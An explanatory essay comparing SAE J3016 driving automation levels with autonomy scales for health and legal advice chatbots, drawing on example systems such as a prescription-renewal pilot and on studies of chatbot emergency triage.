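# Autonomy levels for clinical and advisory chatbots, and what they borrow from driving automation

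## How the driving automation levels are defined

An autonomy scale describes, step by step, how a person and a machine divide a task. The best-known example comes from the car industry, which sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (the person drives) to 5 (the system drives anywhere a person could). Since 2020, authors in medicine, psychotherapy, law and AI governance have proposed similar scales for chatbots, which exchange free text or speech with a person and, in these fields, give health, legal or financial advice or act on it. Whether the driving scheme suits chatbots depends on its exact definitions, which are narrower than the popular charts suggest.

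The definitions come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), which engineers call J3016. SAE is a global association of engineers in the aerospace, car and commercial-vehicle industries. The first edition of J3016, published in January 2014, largely adopted the levels from a 2013 study of the legal consequences of vehicle automation by Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt). SAE added full automation as a sixth category, along with a set of supporting definitions. Eley, King and colleagues (2024), in *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community*, describe how the document has changed to reflect and support what the driving automation community was learning.

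The April 2021 edition is still current. SAE prepared it with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose version, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), differs only in its number, name and minor editorial points. In September 2026 the British Standards Institution's catalogue listed the ISO version as current and under review. Work on a successor began in August 2023, according to the project entry from the German standards institute DIN, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, but neither SAE nor ISO has published one yet.

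### The vocabulary

SAE International calls all the real-time work of operating a vehicle in traffic the "dynamic driving task", or "dynamic task" for short. It has six parts: steering; speeding up and slowing down; watching the surroundings, including recognising what appears and preparing a response; carrying out that response; planning manoeuvres; and making the vehicle conspicuous with lights, horn, signals or gestures. A driver does nearly all of this within a few seconds when they spot a double-parked van, brake a little, check the next lane, signal and pull around it.

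A system counts as driving automation only if it performs part of the dynamic driving task on a sustained basis, which means it responds to events on the road and keeps operating between them. Adaptive cruise control qualifies because it keeps a car at a steady distance from the one ahead. Ordinary cruise control does not, because it holds a set speed whatever the car in front does. Automatic emergency braking does not qualify either, because it acts only briefly and leaves the driver's job unchanged.

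The operating domain ("operational design domain") is the set of conditions a system is designed to work in, such as types of road, weather, light, speed, places and the presence of lane markings. SAE gives the example of a vehicle that runs only inside a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. A brief change in conditions does not necessarily take a vehicle out of its domain. If a motorway system needs visible lane lines and the paint disappears for a short stretch, the system may steer by its digital map or by the car ahead until the lines return. If they stay hidden for longer, it has to prompt the person to take over.

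The fallback is the response when the system can no longer do its part, either because something has failed or because the vehicle is leaving the operating domain. Under SAE's definition, a person who performs the fallback may either continue driving or stop the vehicle, while a system that performs it can only stop the vehicle. In one example, a feature that drives in motorway traffic jams reaches a crash scene it cannot handle, and the person takes the wheel and drives around it. In another, a driverless vehicle in a city centre has a failure, switches on its hazard lights, pulls over to the shoulder, parks and summons help.

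A safe stop, which SAE International calls a "minimal risk condition", is a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. Depending on the fault and the place, the vehicle may stop in its own lane, leave the traffic lanes first, for example by pulling onto the shoulder, or drive itself back to its depot. SAE stresses that driving, performing the fallback and reaching a safe stop are separate functions, so a system that can drive may not be able to do the other two.

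A handover request ("request to intervene") is the alert a Level 3 system issues when a person needs to take over promptly. Suppose a radar sensor fails and the system can no longer detect obstacles reliably. It issues the request, slows the car and keeps driving for several seconds while the person gets back to the controls. SAE asks for enough time for the person to respond appropriately, but gives no figure more exact than "at least several seconds".

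### The six levels

A feature's level depends on whether the system handles steering, speed, or both at once, whether it also watches the road and responds to everything relevant there, whether it performs the fallback, and whether it works only within a limited operating domain. In the levels below, "system" means the driving automation and "person" means the human driver or user.

| Level and SAE name | Who controls steering and speed | Who watches the road and responds | Who performs the fallback | Operating domain | Example |
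|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No Driving Automation | Person | Person | Person | Not applicable | Ordinary car, with or without emergency braking |
| 1, Driver Assistance | Person and system (the system does one of the two) | Person | Person | Limited | Adaptive cruise control |
| 2, Partial Driving Automation | System | Person | Person | Limited | Combined lane and distance keeping on a motorway |
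| 3, Conditional Driving Automation | System | System | Person, on request or on noticing an evident failure | Limited | Traffic-jam feature on a motorway |
| 4, High Driving Automation | System | System | System | Limited | Driverless taxi within a fixed area |
| 5, Full Driving Automation | System | System | System | Unlimited | Car that can use any road a typically skilled driver could |

SAE International calls Levels 1 and 2 "driver support" and reserves the phrase "automated driving system" for Levels 3 to 5, where the machine performs the whole dynamic driving task while switched on. The table simplifies Levels 1 and 2 by showing the person alone as watching the road. A system at these levels detects and responds to some events, such as the car ahead slowing down, but the person has to cover the events the system cannot recognise.

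### From supervising to riding along

At Level 2, the person is the driver throughout, even when the car holds its lane and its distance for miles and looks to a passenger as though it is driving itself. SAE International uses "supervise" to describe what this driver does. The driver watches the road and the system, corrects the system's mistakes, does whatever part of the dynamic driving task the system leaves undone, and takes over immediately when necessary, even if the system has given no alert.

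At Level 3, the person no longer has to supervise the driving. The system monitors its own performance, checks whether it is approaching the edge of its operating domain, and requests a handover when it needs one. SAE calls the person a fallback-ready user, who must be qualified and able to drive, and "receptive". It compares receptivity to noticing a phone ring without having monitored the phone. The user's attention may go elsewhere, but a handover request must be able to bring it back.

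Receptivity also covers some failures that the system does not report. If a front tyre bursts and the car pulls hard to the left, the person should feel it and step in, even if the system has not asked them to. But nobody expects the person to notice if the glass drops out of a wing mirror, because the loss is not apparent and does not affect the system's driving.

If the person does not respond, many vehicles will take a last-resort measure, such as stopping in the lane with the hazard lights on. SAE calls this a failure mitigation strategy, assigns it to the vehicle instead of the automated driving system, and does not use it to define the levels. A Level 3 car with this feature is still Level 3 because its design relies on a person for the fallback.

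Unlike a Level 3 system, a Level 4 system does not rely on the user to take over. It can always perform the fallback and reach a safe stop by itself, so the person inside is a passenger. SAE gives the example of a motorway feature whose user has fallen asleep. As the motorway ends, the system alerts the user that it is time to drive. If the user stays asleep, the vehicle brings itself to a safe stop. The alert resembles a handover request, but SAE does not call it one because safety does not depend on the user responding.

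A Level 4 feature must always be able to reach a safe stop without a person's help within its operating domain. Some Level 3 features can reach a safe stop when the road has a clear shoulder, but not when it has none. SAE International still classes them as Level 3 because a person must act in the remaining cases. This holds however rarely a person is needed, so such a feature does not count as "nearly Level 4".

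The user's right to take back control also changes between Level 3 and Level 4. A Level 3 system must hand over control immediately when the user asks, since the user may have noticed a fault that the system cannot detect. A Level 4 system may delay the handover. In a tight bend, it can hand over gradually as the person's steering shows that they are fully engaged, and in a convoy with small gaps between vehicles, it can wait until it has left the convoy. Some Level 4 vehicles have no driving controls.

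A vehicle with an empty driver's seat can be Level 3 or Level 4. The feature is Level 3 if its design requires a remote person to perform the fallback, even with nobody on board. A Level 4 vehicle may stop before an object in its lane and consult a remote assistant, who sees through the cameras that the object is an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed. The vehicle remains Level 4 because it still does all the driving.

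Level 5 is Level 4 without a limited operating domain. In *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation*, Božović (2026) uses Waymo's driverless cars as the current example of Level 4 and treats Level 5 as the hard remaining goal. SAE measures Level 5 against a typically skilled human driver, so a Level 5 vehicle may still stop safely during floods, glare ice or a white-out and wait for conditions to clear. A car that can use every road in the United States would also still be Level 5 if only legal restrictions kept it from crossing into Canada.

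### What a level does and does not tell

SAE International attaches a long list of cautions to its six levels, but writers who borrow the levels may leave these out. The most important is that manufacturers assign the level, based on what they designed the feature to do and what they expect of its user. SAE holds that no test or set of tests is complete enough to establish a feature's level conclusively. A prototype intended for Level 4 is therefore Level 4 during road trials, even with a test driver at the wheel ready to intervene. A Level 5 system would stay at Level 5 even if it met one road it could not handle. Likewise, a Level 3 user who dozes off is still the fallback-ready user, though failing in that role, just as a driver who neglects the road at Level 1 or 2 is still the driver. A level thus describes the intended division of labour between machine and person, not how well either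 performs.

SAE also describes the levels as nominal, not ordinal, meaning that the numbers label kinds, as blood groups do, and do not rank merit, technical difficulty or date of deployment. Airport shuttles have run without drivers on closed tracks for decades, which makes them Level 4, while a Level 3 feature that handles mixed traffic and bad weather on open roads is much harder to build. Because the levels are kinds, SAE also rules out fractions such as "Level 2.5", which would make it unclear who has which job. The nominal description fits a little awkwardly with the table, which does order the levels by who does what. The system's share of the work never shrinks from one row to the next, and SAE itself counts a "step-wise progression" among its improvements on the German levels.

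Levels apply to features, and one vehicle can have several features at different levels. The same car might offer adaptive cruise control (Level 1), motorway assistance (Level 2), a traffic-jam feature (Level 3) and automated valet parking (Level 4). Its driver might use all four on one journey and drive unaided in between, and the level at any moment is that of the feature in use. SAE advises against describing vehicles themselves as automated, though phrases such as "a Level 3 car" are common shorthand. In effect, it makes an exception for vehicles built solely for driverless operation, because the vehicle and its feature have the same level.

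The shuttles also show that the levels combine two separate questions, who does the driving and under what conditions. SAE International calls these questions "orthogonal" but combines them in a single row of numbers for simplicity. Only Level 5 is defined as having no limits on the conditions. From Level 1 to Level 4, the number doesn't specify them, so "Level 4" can equally describe a parking feature, a motorway feature or a city taxi. An accurate description needs both the level and the operating domain, a pair that SAE calls a usage specification. The idea still needs work, and in February 2024 NIST, the US standards institute, took part in the first meeting of an SAE group set up to develop it.

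Use of J3016 is voluntary, and SAE presents it as a set of agreed terms, without requirements or judgments about performance. A feature that does not meet the definition of Level 4 belongs at another level, but it is not necessarily unsafe. In an interview in SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), the committee's chair compared J3016 to a constitution, with more detailed documents on matters such as system architecture and testing beneath it.

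Some governments now attach binding rules to the levels. In June 2026 China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a draft mandatory safety standard, planned to take effect on 1 July 2027. The Chinese business news service 贝壳财经 reported in *自动驾驶新国标公示，要求系统应达到“合格驾驶人”水平* (2026) that every automated driving system would have to be at least as safe as a competent and attentive driver, with separate lists of minimum skills for Levels 3 and 4. Here, too, a higher level does not always require a longer list of skills. A Level 3 system would have to be able to cross junctions other than roundabouts, but Level 4 has two alternative lists, and the shorter one requires only keeping a lane, changing lanes and moving around an obstacle.

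SAE International's levels do not count systems that only inform, alert or warn the driver. A lane-departure alarm or a blind-spot light may save lives, but it performs no part of the dynamic driving task and does not change the driver's role, so a car with only such devices is at Level 0, however many it has. A car rises above Level 0 only when a machine takes over some of the driving.

Trip planning is also outside the dynamic driving task. SAE follows a division of driving effort into three kinds that comes from 1980s psychology. Operational effort covers split-second corrections of steering and braking, tactical effort covers manoeuvres such as overtaking or choosing a speed, and strategic effort covers whether, when and where to travel, and by which route. The dynamic driving task includes only the first two. A fleet operator may automate the choice of route and even of destination,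 but SAE treats these as choices made for purposes that a user has set, even at Level 5.

This is one reason why SAE rejects the word "autonomous". In robotics the term once meant a system with both the ability and the authority to make decisions by itself, but SAE complains that people now use it for almost any automated function. The word also hides whether a vehicle depends on outside help, such as data it receives from elsewhere. In law, autonomy means self-government, but even the most advanced driving system runs on algorithms and follows its users' commands. SAE prefers "automation", with the level attached, and also warns against "self-driving", "unmanned" and saying who has "control" without qualification. SAE International's own *SAE updates J3016 automated-driving graphic* (2019), which announces a new consumer chart, nevertheless describes Level 5 as "full vehicle autonomy".

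### The older ten-step scale

Graded automation is much older than J3016. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people remotely operate underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed a ten-step scale that has influenced the study of automation since. At step 1 the person does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out. At step 2 the computer helps by setting out the options, at step 3 it also suggests one, and at step 4 it selects an action that the person may or may not take. At step 5 it carries out the action if the person approves, and at step 6 it announces the action in time for the person to stop it. From step 7 the computer does the whole job, then tells the person everything it did (7), only what the person asks about (8), or only what it judges the person should know (9). At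 step 10 it also decides whether to do the job at all. The scale grades how a decision is made and has separate steps for suggestion, approval and veto, none of which has its own driving level. It does not include an operating domain, a fallback or a safe stop.

Other fields probably copied the driving version because people outside engineering already knew it. SAE International had condensed it into a chart for consumers, and the US Department of Transportation had written the six levels into its policy on automated vehicles. According to the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking, the department's adoption made the levels the de facto global standard.

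## What task a health or advice chatbot performs, and who is in charge of it

The driving levels divide one task between a person and a machine, so a chatbot scale modeled on them also needs a task to divide. The obvious candidate is the consultation, in which someone brings a problem to a doctor, therapist or lawyer and leaves with a diagnosis, a plan or advice.

### The steps of a consultation

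The Calgary-Cambridge guide, a basis for training medical students and doctors, identifies six steps in a visit to a general practitioner. *The person-based development and realist evaluation of a summary report* lists them as initiating, gathering information, providing structure, building the relationship, explaining and planning, and closing. *The Structure of Clinical Consultation* found a similar sequence in 25 real consultations: an opening, history-taking, an examination, a diagnosis, treatment and a closing. Neither list includes a step for noticing danger, probably because signs of danger can appear at any point, such as when a patient first mentions chest pain while leaving.

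Dividing the consultation by the work someone has to do is more useful for a comparison with driving. That work consists of gathering the history, noticing danger, interpreting, recommending, acting and following up. These steps fit a well-known model from automation research. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) sorts the work that machines can take over into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Designers can automate each function to a different degree. Sheridan also co-wrote the ten-step scale of 1978, which mostly graded how a decision is made. The later model adds the work before the decision and separates out the work after it.

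| Step | With a patient who has chest pain | Function | Nearest part of driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering the history | Asking when the pain began and whether it spreads | Acquiring information | Watching the road |
| Noticing danger | Spotting signs of a possible heart attack | Acquiring and analysing information | Recognising a hazard |
| Interpreting | Weighing a heart attack against a strained muscle | Analysing information | Working out what the hazard is |
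| Recommending | Advising an ambulance, a test or rest | Selecting a decision | Planning a manoeuvre |
| Acting | Calling the ambulance or ordering the test | Carrying out the decision | Steering and braking |
| Following up | Asking the next day whether the pain has gone | Acquiring information again | Checking the result of the manoeuvre |

A consultation resembles the dynamic driving task up to a point. In both, someone takes in a changing situation, works out what it means, chooses a response, carries it out and checks the result. *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* (2025) recommends choosing the form of automation separately for each of these activities in clinical work, much as a car can control its speed automatically while the driver steers.

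The steps are harder to separate than they appear in the table. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's g-AMIE, which takes a patient's history by text and leaves the diagnosis and plan for a doctor to authorise. It starts with broad questions until it has enough for a provisional list of diagnoses, then picks questions that help to tell them apart. It ends by summarising the history so that the patient can correct it. Interpretation therefore shapes the history before anyone recommends anything, and a symptom that nobody asks about may never enter the record. Drivers also look where they expect trouble, but where they look does not change which vehicles are on the road.

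A chatbot also depends heavily on what the person reports. *Enhancing User-Interviewing During Design Thinking* includes a physical examination among the tasks in the Calgary-Cambridge guide, and a text-based chatbot cannot perform one. Outside records can fill some gaps. Utah is piloting a chatbot for renewing prescriptions and has considered whether to require these records. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) weighs the advantages of seeing a patient's existing health record against how little information clinicians often have when they renew prescriptions.

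SAE's requirement that driving automation be sustained fits chatbots less well. A typical chatbot responds to each message, then does nothing until the next one arrives. If the person with chest pain stops typing, the chatbot does not detect this unless its makers have added a timer or alarm.

Driving and consulting also differ in who chooses the goal. A driver's destination is chosen outside the dynamic driving task, but people often come to a consultation without knowing their goal, partly to get help choosing one. A tenant with an eviction notice may want to know whether to fight it, negotiate or move. Recommending therefore partly overlaps with the strategic choices that J3016 excludes, even though it may be the most important thing a professional does.

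### Five example systems

How much of this work a chatbot performs varies widely. Five examples cover most of the range.

- Example A suggests possible diagnoses to a doctor, who has seen the patient and decides what to do. G-AMIE is a more ambitious relative, since it also questions the patient and drafts the plan.
- Example B treats insomnia by chatting with patients while a therapist watches. It comes from Stade, Stirman and colleagues (2024), who in *Large language models could change the future of behavioral healthcare* imagine chatbots delivering cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia, a structured talking treatment. In this version, the chatbot runs the conversation and the therapist takes over when needed.
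- Example C renews prescriptions without a doctor reviewing each one. Its model is the Utah pilot, run by the company Doctronic.
- Example D is a general-purpose chatbot that someone at home asks about chest pain.
- Example E is a chatbot that advises a tenant on an eviction notice. It reads the notice, explains the law and may draft a reply.

The pilot in Example C began with closer supervision than its design calls for in the long run. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows the chatbot to renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but not to start a new drug, change a treatment or renew controlled substances. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label, and the software checks a prescription database for anything more recent.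 It then takes an eight-part history covering the drug and dose, the condition it treats, how well the drug works, side effects, interactions, recent changes in health, allergies and symptoms. If the answers fit the clinical guidelines, the renewal goes straight to the pharmacy; otherwise, the case goes to a doctor.

For the first 250 patients, however, a doctor must check every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported in July that doctors were still reviewing all renewals and that the company expected to move to full automation soon. Example C is based on the intended design, just as SAE classifies a prototype by its intended design.

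The table shows who does what in each example when everything goes as planned.

| Example | Acquires information | Analyses it | Selects a decision | Carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, diagnosis adviser | Doctor | Doctor and chatbot | Doctor | Doctor and patient |
| B, insomnia therapy | Chatbot, from the patient | Chatbot, with the therapist watching | Chatbot, unless the therapist steps in | Chatbot in the session, patient at night |
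| C, prescription renewal | Chatbot, from the patient and a database | Chatbot | Chatbot | Chatbot, then pharmacist and patient |
| D, chest pain at home | Chatbot, from the user | Chatbot | User, on the chatbot's advice | User |
| E, eviction notice | Chatbot, from the tenant and the notice | Chatbot | Tenant, on the chatbot's advice | Tenant |

### Advice and action

J3016 puts systems that only inform, alert or warn at level 0. Read literally, this rule puts the diagnosis adviser, the home chatbot and the tenant's chatbot in the same class as a lane-departure alarm. That is reasonable for the diagnosis adviser, which works alongside a trained doctor, but odd for the home and tenant's chatbots, which may do all the expert reasoning.

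Some people who adapt the scheme override the exclusion. *BehaviorSFT* (2025) proposes applying levels like those used in driving automation to a "dynamic clinical task". It places software that provides information or simple alerts at Level 1, although such software performs no part of that task under the paper's own definition. It is therefore unclear what Level 1 measures.

SAE International's levels of driving automation exclude systems that do none of the driving and leave the driver's role unchanged. Neither condition clearly applies to a health chatbot used at home. A person with chest pain might otherwise have phoned a doctor, who would have asked the questions and interpreted the answers. The chatbot now does both without a doctor involved.

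If a car had a blacked-out windscreen and a computer told the driver exactly when to steer and brake, the driver would be following instructions they could not check. J3016 would put this car at Level 0 because the computer never moves the controls. That hardly matters for a driving standard, since nobody sells such a car, but a person relying on a chatbot for medical or legal advice can be in much the same position as the driver.

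The usual response to this problem is that advice can settle a decision without carrying it out. In *Levels of Autonomy and Safety Assurance for AI-based Clinical Decision Systems*, Festor, Habli and colleagues (2021) point out that an autonomous car has to steer and brake, whereas a clinical system need not directly control the intervention. They allow for software that determines a drug dose, which a human then gives to the patient. Hospitals already divide work this way among people. When a nurse administers a dose that a doctor ordered, people still consider the treatment the doctor's choice.

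The argument is weakest for the diagnosis adviser. Festor and colleagues compare such software to satellite navigation, which a driver can ignore in favour of signs and maps, and they expect a clinical team to be able to manage without it. The comparison counts against applying the driving levels strictly, because SAE excludes route guidance from the dynamic driving task. It also assumes that the doctor still thinks independently. If a doctor starts accepting the top suggestion without checking, the software determines the diagnosis even though its design has not changed.

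The argument is needed for only part of what the insomnia chatbot does, because in talking therapies the conversation is itself treatment. The philosopher J. L. Austin called an utterance "performative" when saying it does something, as a promise does. *The Structure of Clinical Consultation* applies the idea to doctors' opening words in a consultation. It fits therapy even better, because a question that leads a patient to doubt that one bad night will ruin the week is already an intervention. A sleep schedule is closer to ordinary advice, since the patient still has to get out of bed at the agreed time.

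The prescription chatbot sends the renewal to a pharmacy itself. If the general-purpose chatbot correctly told the same patient to keep taking their tablets, no pharmacy would dispense them on that advice. The two systems could be equally capable, but only the prescription chatbot has permission to renew a prescription. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) described the pilot as the first state-approved programme in the country to let an AI system "legally participate in medical decision-making" for renewals.

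When someone at home has chest pain, a chatbot's advice to call an ambulance has no effect until the person picks up the phone, but advice that it's probably a strained muscle and to see how they feel tomorrow takes effect if they do nothing. Reassurance is therefore closer to action than a warning is, and mistaken reassurance is also the more dangerous error if the person is having a heart attack.

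The eviction notice works similarly when it carries a deadline. If the chatbot wrongly tells the tenant that the notice is invalid and can be ignored, the tenant can miss the deadline just by doing nothing. If the chatbot drafts a reply and the tenant signs and sends it unread, its wording reaches the landlord or the court unchanged, and the tenant has carried out the decision while contributing little to it.

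Counting settled decisions places the home chatbot and the tenant's chatbot on a scale, but their position then depends on the user. A nurse may treat an answer about chest pain as one opinion among several, while a frightened person with no medical training may treat the same answer as final. Trials have examined what lay users do with such answers. Under J3016, the manufacturer sets the level. If the same rule applied to chatbots, a developer could declare its chatbot to be for information only and keep it at Level 0, however many people relied on it to decide whether to go to hospital.

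### Who corresponds to the driver

SAE International defines a driver as a user who performs, in real time, some or all of the dynamic driving task or its fallback. It also recognises passengers, remote assistants, and the dispatchers who put driverless vehicles into service. These roles do not overlap, but one person can move between them during a trip.

The definition works well on the road because the person in the driver's seat can normally see the road, knows how to drive, can reach the controls and is likely to be hurt in a crash. A consultation divides the equivalent knowledge, control and risk between doctor and patient, even when no software is involved. The doctor has the training and the authority to prescribe. The patient knows the symptoms, accepts or refuses the treatment, and lives with the result. Patients also supply much of the information and carry out much of the plan,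 so their role is more active than a passenger's.

With the diagnosis adviser, the doctor is clearly the closest counterpart to the driver. The same is broadly true of g-AMIE, which may not give patients "individualized medical advice" while it takes the history. Vedadi and colleagues define this as a patient-specific diagnosis or recommendation for managing the condition. Afterwards a doctor reads the summary, edits it if necessary, and either authorises the message to the patient or arranges a follow-up consultation. The doctor remains accountable for the decision but, unlike SAE's driver, does not work in real time. This delay is possible because the advice has no effect until the doctor approves it, whereas steering a moving car cannot wait for approval.

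A therapist who watches the insomnia chatbot live and corrects it during the conversation is closer to a Level 2 driver. If the therapist only reads the transcript that evening, nobody is driving in SAE's sense during the session. The patient is not the driver either, even though they can end the conversation at any time, because they came for help with a problem they could not solve alone.

Once it runs as designed, the prescription chatbot has an operator but no human driver. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy makes Doctronic fully responsible for monitoring, operating and maintaining the service, and patients who are harmed can still seek legal remedies from the company. J3016 describes a similar role for the organisation that runs a driverless fleet, which checks that vehicles are ready, sends them out, manages emergencies and answers to the police, but does not drive.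 The pharmacist sees that a renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to a doctor, and the patient can ask for a doctor at any point. If neither does so, the renewal goes through without a clinician approving it.

This troubles some doctors. US law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, and Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania told Perrone that Utah had in effect given a medical licence to something that is not human. On that view, the software is in the driver's role. Perrone also reports that the programme's five-member oversight board consists of AI specialists, none of them doctors, and that 11 members of the state's medical licensing board called for the programme to be halted, citing side effects and drug interactions.

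When a user at home with chest pain consults a chatbot, only the user can act, so a literal reading of J3016 makes them the driver. But SAE expects even a Level 3 user, who just stands by, to be qualified to drive, and this user probably has no training in telling a heart attack from a strained muscle. The chatbot may be able to tell the difference, but in this example it cannot call an ambulance or check that the user has called one. The company that supplies the chatbot is more like a carmaker than a fleet operator, because it has nobody monitoring the conversation.

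As a chatbot becomes more autonomous, it can take over more of the judging, while the user still has to act on the result. *Autonomy for Older Adult-Agent Interaction* (2025) divides a search for health information into stages and describes how much an AI agent might do at each. At the low end, older adults choose the sources and read the top results themselves. At the high end, the agent chooses the sources, combines their contents and suggests what to look for next. This saves effort, but the paper warns of over-reliance.

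The tenant is in the same position. They can answer the notice, negotiate or leave, but may not know whether the notice is valid or which facts affect its validity. The chatbot may be able to explain the law, but only the tenant can decide whether keeping the flat is worth a fight. A lawyer could judge the case and act on the tenant's behalf, just as a doctor could assess the chest pain and send for an ambulance. The tenant has until the deadline to find a lawyer, while the person with chest pain may have only minutes to reach a doctor.

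## Operating limits, handover and safe stopping in a conversation

J3016 separates its higher levels by who takes over when a system reaches the limits of its abilities. A chatbot scale that borrows these levels therefore has to define what those limits are in a conversation, who takes over when the chatbot reaches them, and what counts as stopped.

### What fixes a chatbot's operating domain

A car's operating domain consists of facts about the road, the weather and its speed, most of which its cameras, sensors and maps can check, whereas a chatbot's would consist largely of facts about the user. Daniel Barron, a contributor to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care*, argues that safety has meaning only for a specific task, and that developers must make clear which task a tool performs and what its limits are. For the insomnia chatbot in Example B, the limits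 might look like this.

| Condition | Possible limit | How the chatbot would know |
|---|---|---|
| Health problem | Insomnia, with no other disorder that needs treatment first | A questionnaire and the patient's answers |
| Age group | Adults | The patient's word, or an identity check |
| Language | Languages in which the makers have tested it | The messages themselves |
| Severity | No suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania | Whatever the patient chooses to disclose |
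| Permitted actions | Teaching, sleep diaries and sleep schedules, but no advice on drugs | Rules in the software |

Severity is the hardest of these limits to check, because a text-based chatbot has only the messages to go on and people hold things back even from doctors. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites a study of 35 consultations in British general practice in which only four patients raised everything they had wanted to discuss. Some people also do not realise that they are ill. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) notes that someone with mania may want to talk about a grand plan and never mention their health.

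One precaution is to screen users before their first conversation. In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences collection, Alison Darcy describes how her company did this for Woebot, a mental health chatbot launched in 2017. Woebot then repeatedly reminded users that it was not a crisis service and that nobody was reading their messages in real time, and it redirected them to human services when it detected worrying language. Darcy reports more than 1.5 million users and no serious adverse events, although a company can count only the events it learns about. Screening shows only that a user was within the operating domain at the start.

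### When an insomnia patient mentions suicide

Suppose the patient in Example B has written nine messages about going to bed at eleven, waking at four and dreading the next night. In the tenth, they add that on the worst nights they wonder whether there is any point in carrying on.

Some of the evidence may have come earlier. Peart and colleagues report that experts whom the American Association of Suicidology brought together sorted the warning signs into two groups. Acute signs, such as a threat to kill oneself, call for immediate help. Broader signs, such as feeling hopeless, pulling away from other people, or a change in mood or sleep, call for contact with a mental health professional. But this patient came because of poor sleep, so the chatbot cannot stop for poor sleep alone. It has to detect when poor sleep appears alongside other signs.

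Even after the tenth message, the degree of danger is unclear. In *Context presentation and native conversation structure in large language model responses*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had experts grade statements for a test of three chatbots. The scale ran from 0 (distress with no sign of suicide risk) to 4 (acute risk requiring immediate outside help). This patient's remark would probably rate a 2, for possible or indirect risk, which calls for clarification. The obvious next step is to ask directly about suicidal thoughts, and the answer could raise or lower the rating. The chatbot therefore has to keep talking outside its operating domain to find out how serious the risk is.

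SAE International allows a driving system to leave its operating domain temporarily while it performs the fallback. The system's makers may restrict its speed or steering during that time, which engineers call "limp-home mode". A chatbot could likewise suspend the sleep programme and ask only about the patient's safety and who is nearby.

A therapist who is watching the conversation live can step in whether or not the chatbot raises an alarm. If the therapist reads transcripts in the evening instead, the chatbot has to detect danger without help, then either reach someone quickly or leave the patient in a safe state.

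### Whether current models notice an emergency

*Risks from Language Models for Automated Mental Healthcare* (Grabb, Lamparth and Vasan, 2024) tested fourteen language models with questions written by clinicians about conditions such as psychosis, mania and suicidal thoughts. No model matched the standard of a human professional, and most could have harmed a user in an emergency.

Newer models identify most psychiatric emergencies when a user sets everything out in one message. Weilnhammer and colleagues gave 15 chatbots 112 invented cases, divided equally among four levels of urgency: routine care, assessment within a week, assessment within 24 to 48 hours, and immediate help. Each message contained all the relevant facts, and the chatbot had to choose the level. The chatbots underrated 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), each time by one level. They often identified the person's severe deterioration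 but cited the absence of suicidal intent or current violence as a reason to wait. Across all cases, 763 of the 786 wrong answers overstated the urgency.

A test of physical emergencies gave a much worse figure, though from few cases. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, found that OpenAI's consumer health tool underrated the urgency of emergencies in 33 of 64 responses. All 64 came from variants of four case descriptions, two about a severe asthma attack and two about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. In a supplementary test with four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, the tool missed none.

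The format of the answer also affects the result. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, ran the same four descriptions through six other models. The models underrated 17% of the emergencies when they had to choose a letter under the original instructions, and 50% when they answered patient-style messages in their own words. In every free-text error, the model advised getting care the same day, which the graders scored as less than an emergency. Many free-text answers also told the patient to check something first and seek urgent help depending on the result. That is normal in a conversation, but a test that ends after one reply cannot show what the chatbot would have done next.

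### Warning signs spread over a conversation

Models do worse when warning signs arrive gradually, as they do in Example B. Peart and colleagues worked with three community mental health support workers to write nine scenarios about depression, psychosis and domestic abuse. In each, a user makes the same 21 everyday requests, such as help with a message to a friend or a meal from leftovers. Five worrying remarks appear either together in the last message or one at a time, in every fifth message starting with the first. One of the milder remarks is an apology for being slow after sleeping badly.

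Two support workers decided how strong a response each scenario needed, from a gentle suggestion of support to putting the task aside. The researchers then checked whether each model's reply to the last message met that standard, and the table shows the share of conversations in which it did.

| Model | Remarks together in one message | Remarks spread over 21 messages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
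| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

The support workers hardly lowered their expectations when the remarks were spread out, so the drop reflects a change in the models' behaviour. GPT-5.5 still suggested support in 71% of the spread-out conversations, but usually too little for the situation. Grok 4.3 was the extreme case, failing to acknowledge the distress at all in 57% of them. The researchers tested the models in June and July 2026 with reasoning switched off and without the extra safety software used in consumer products, so people using the apps may get different responses.

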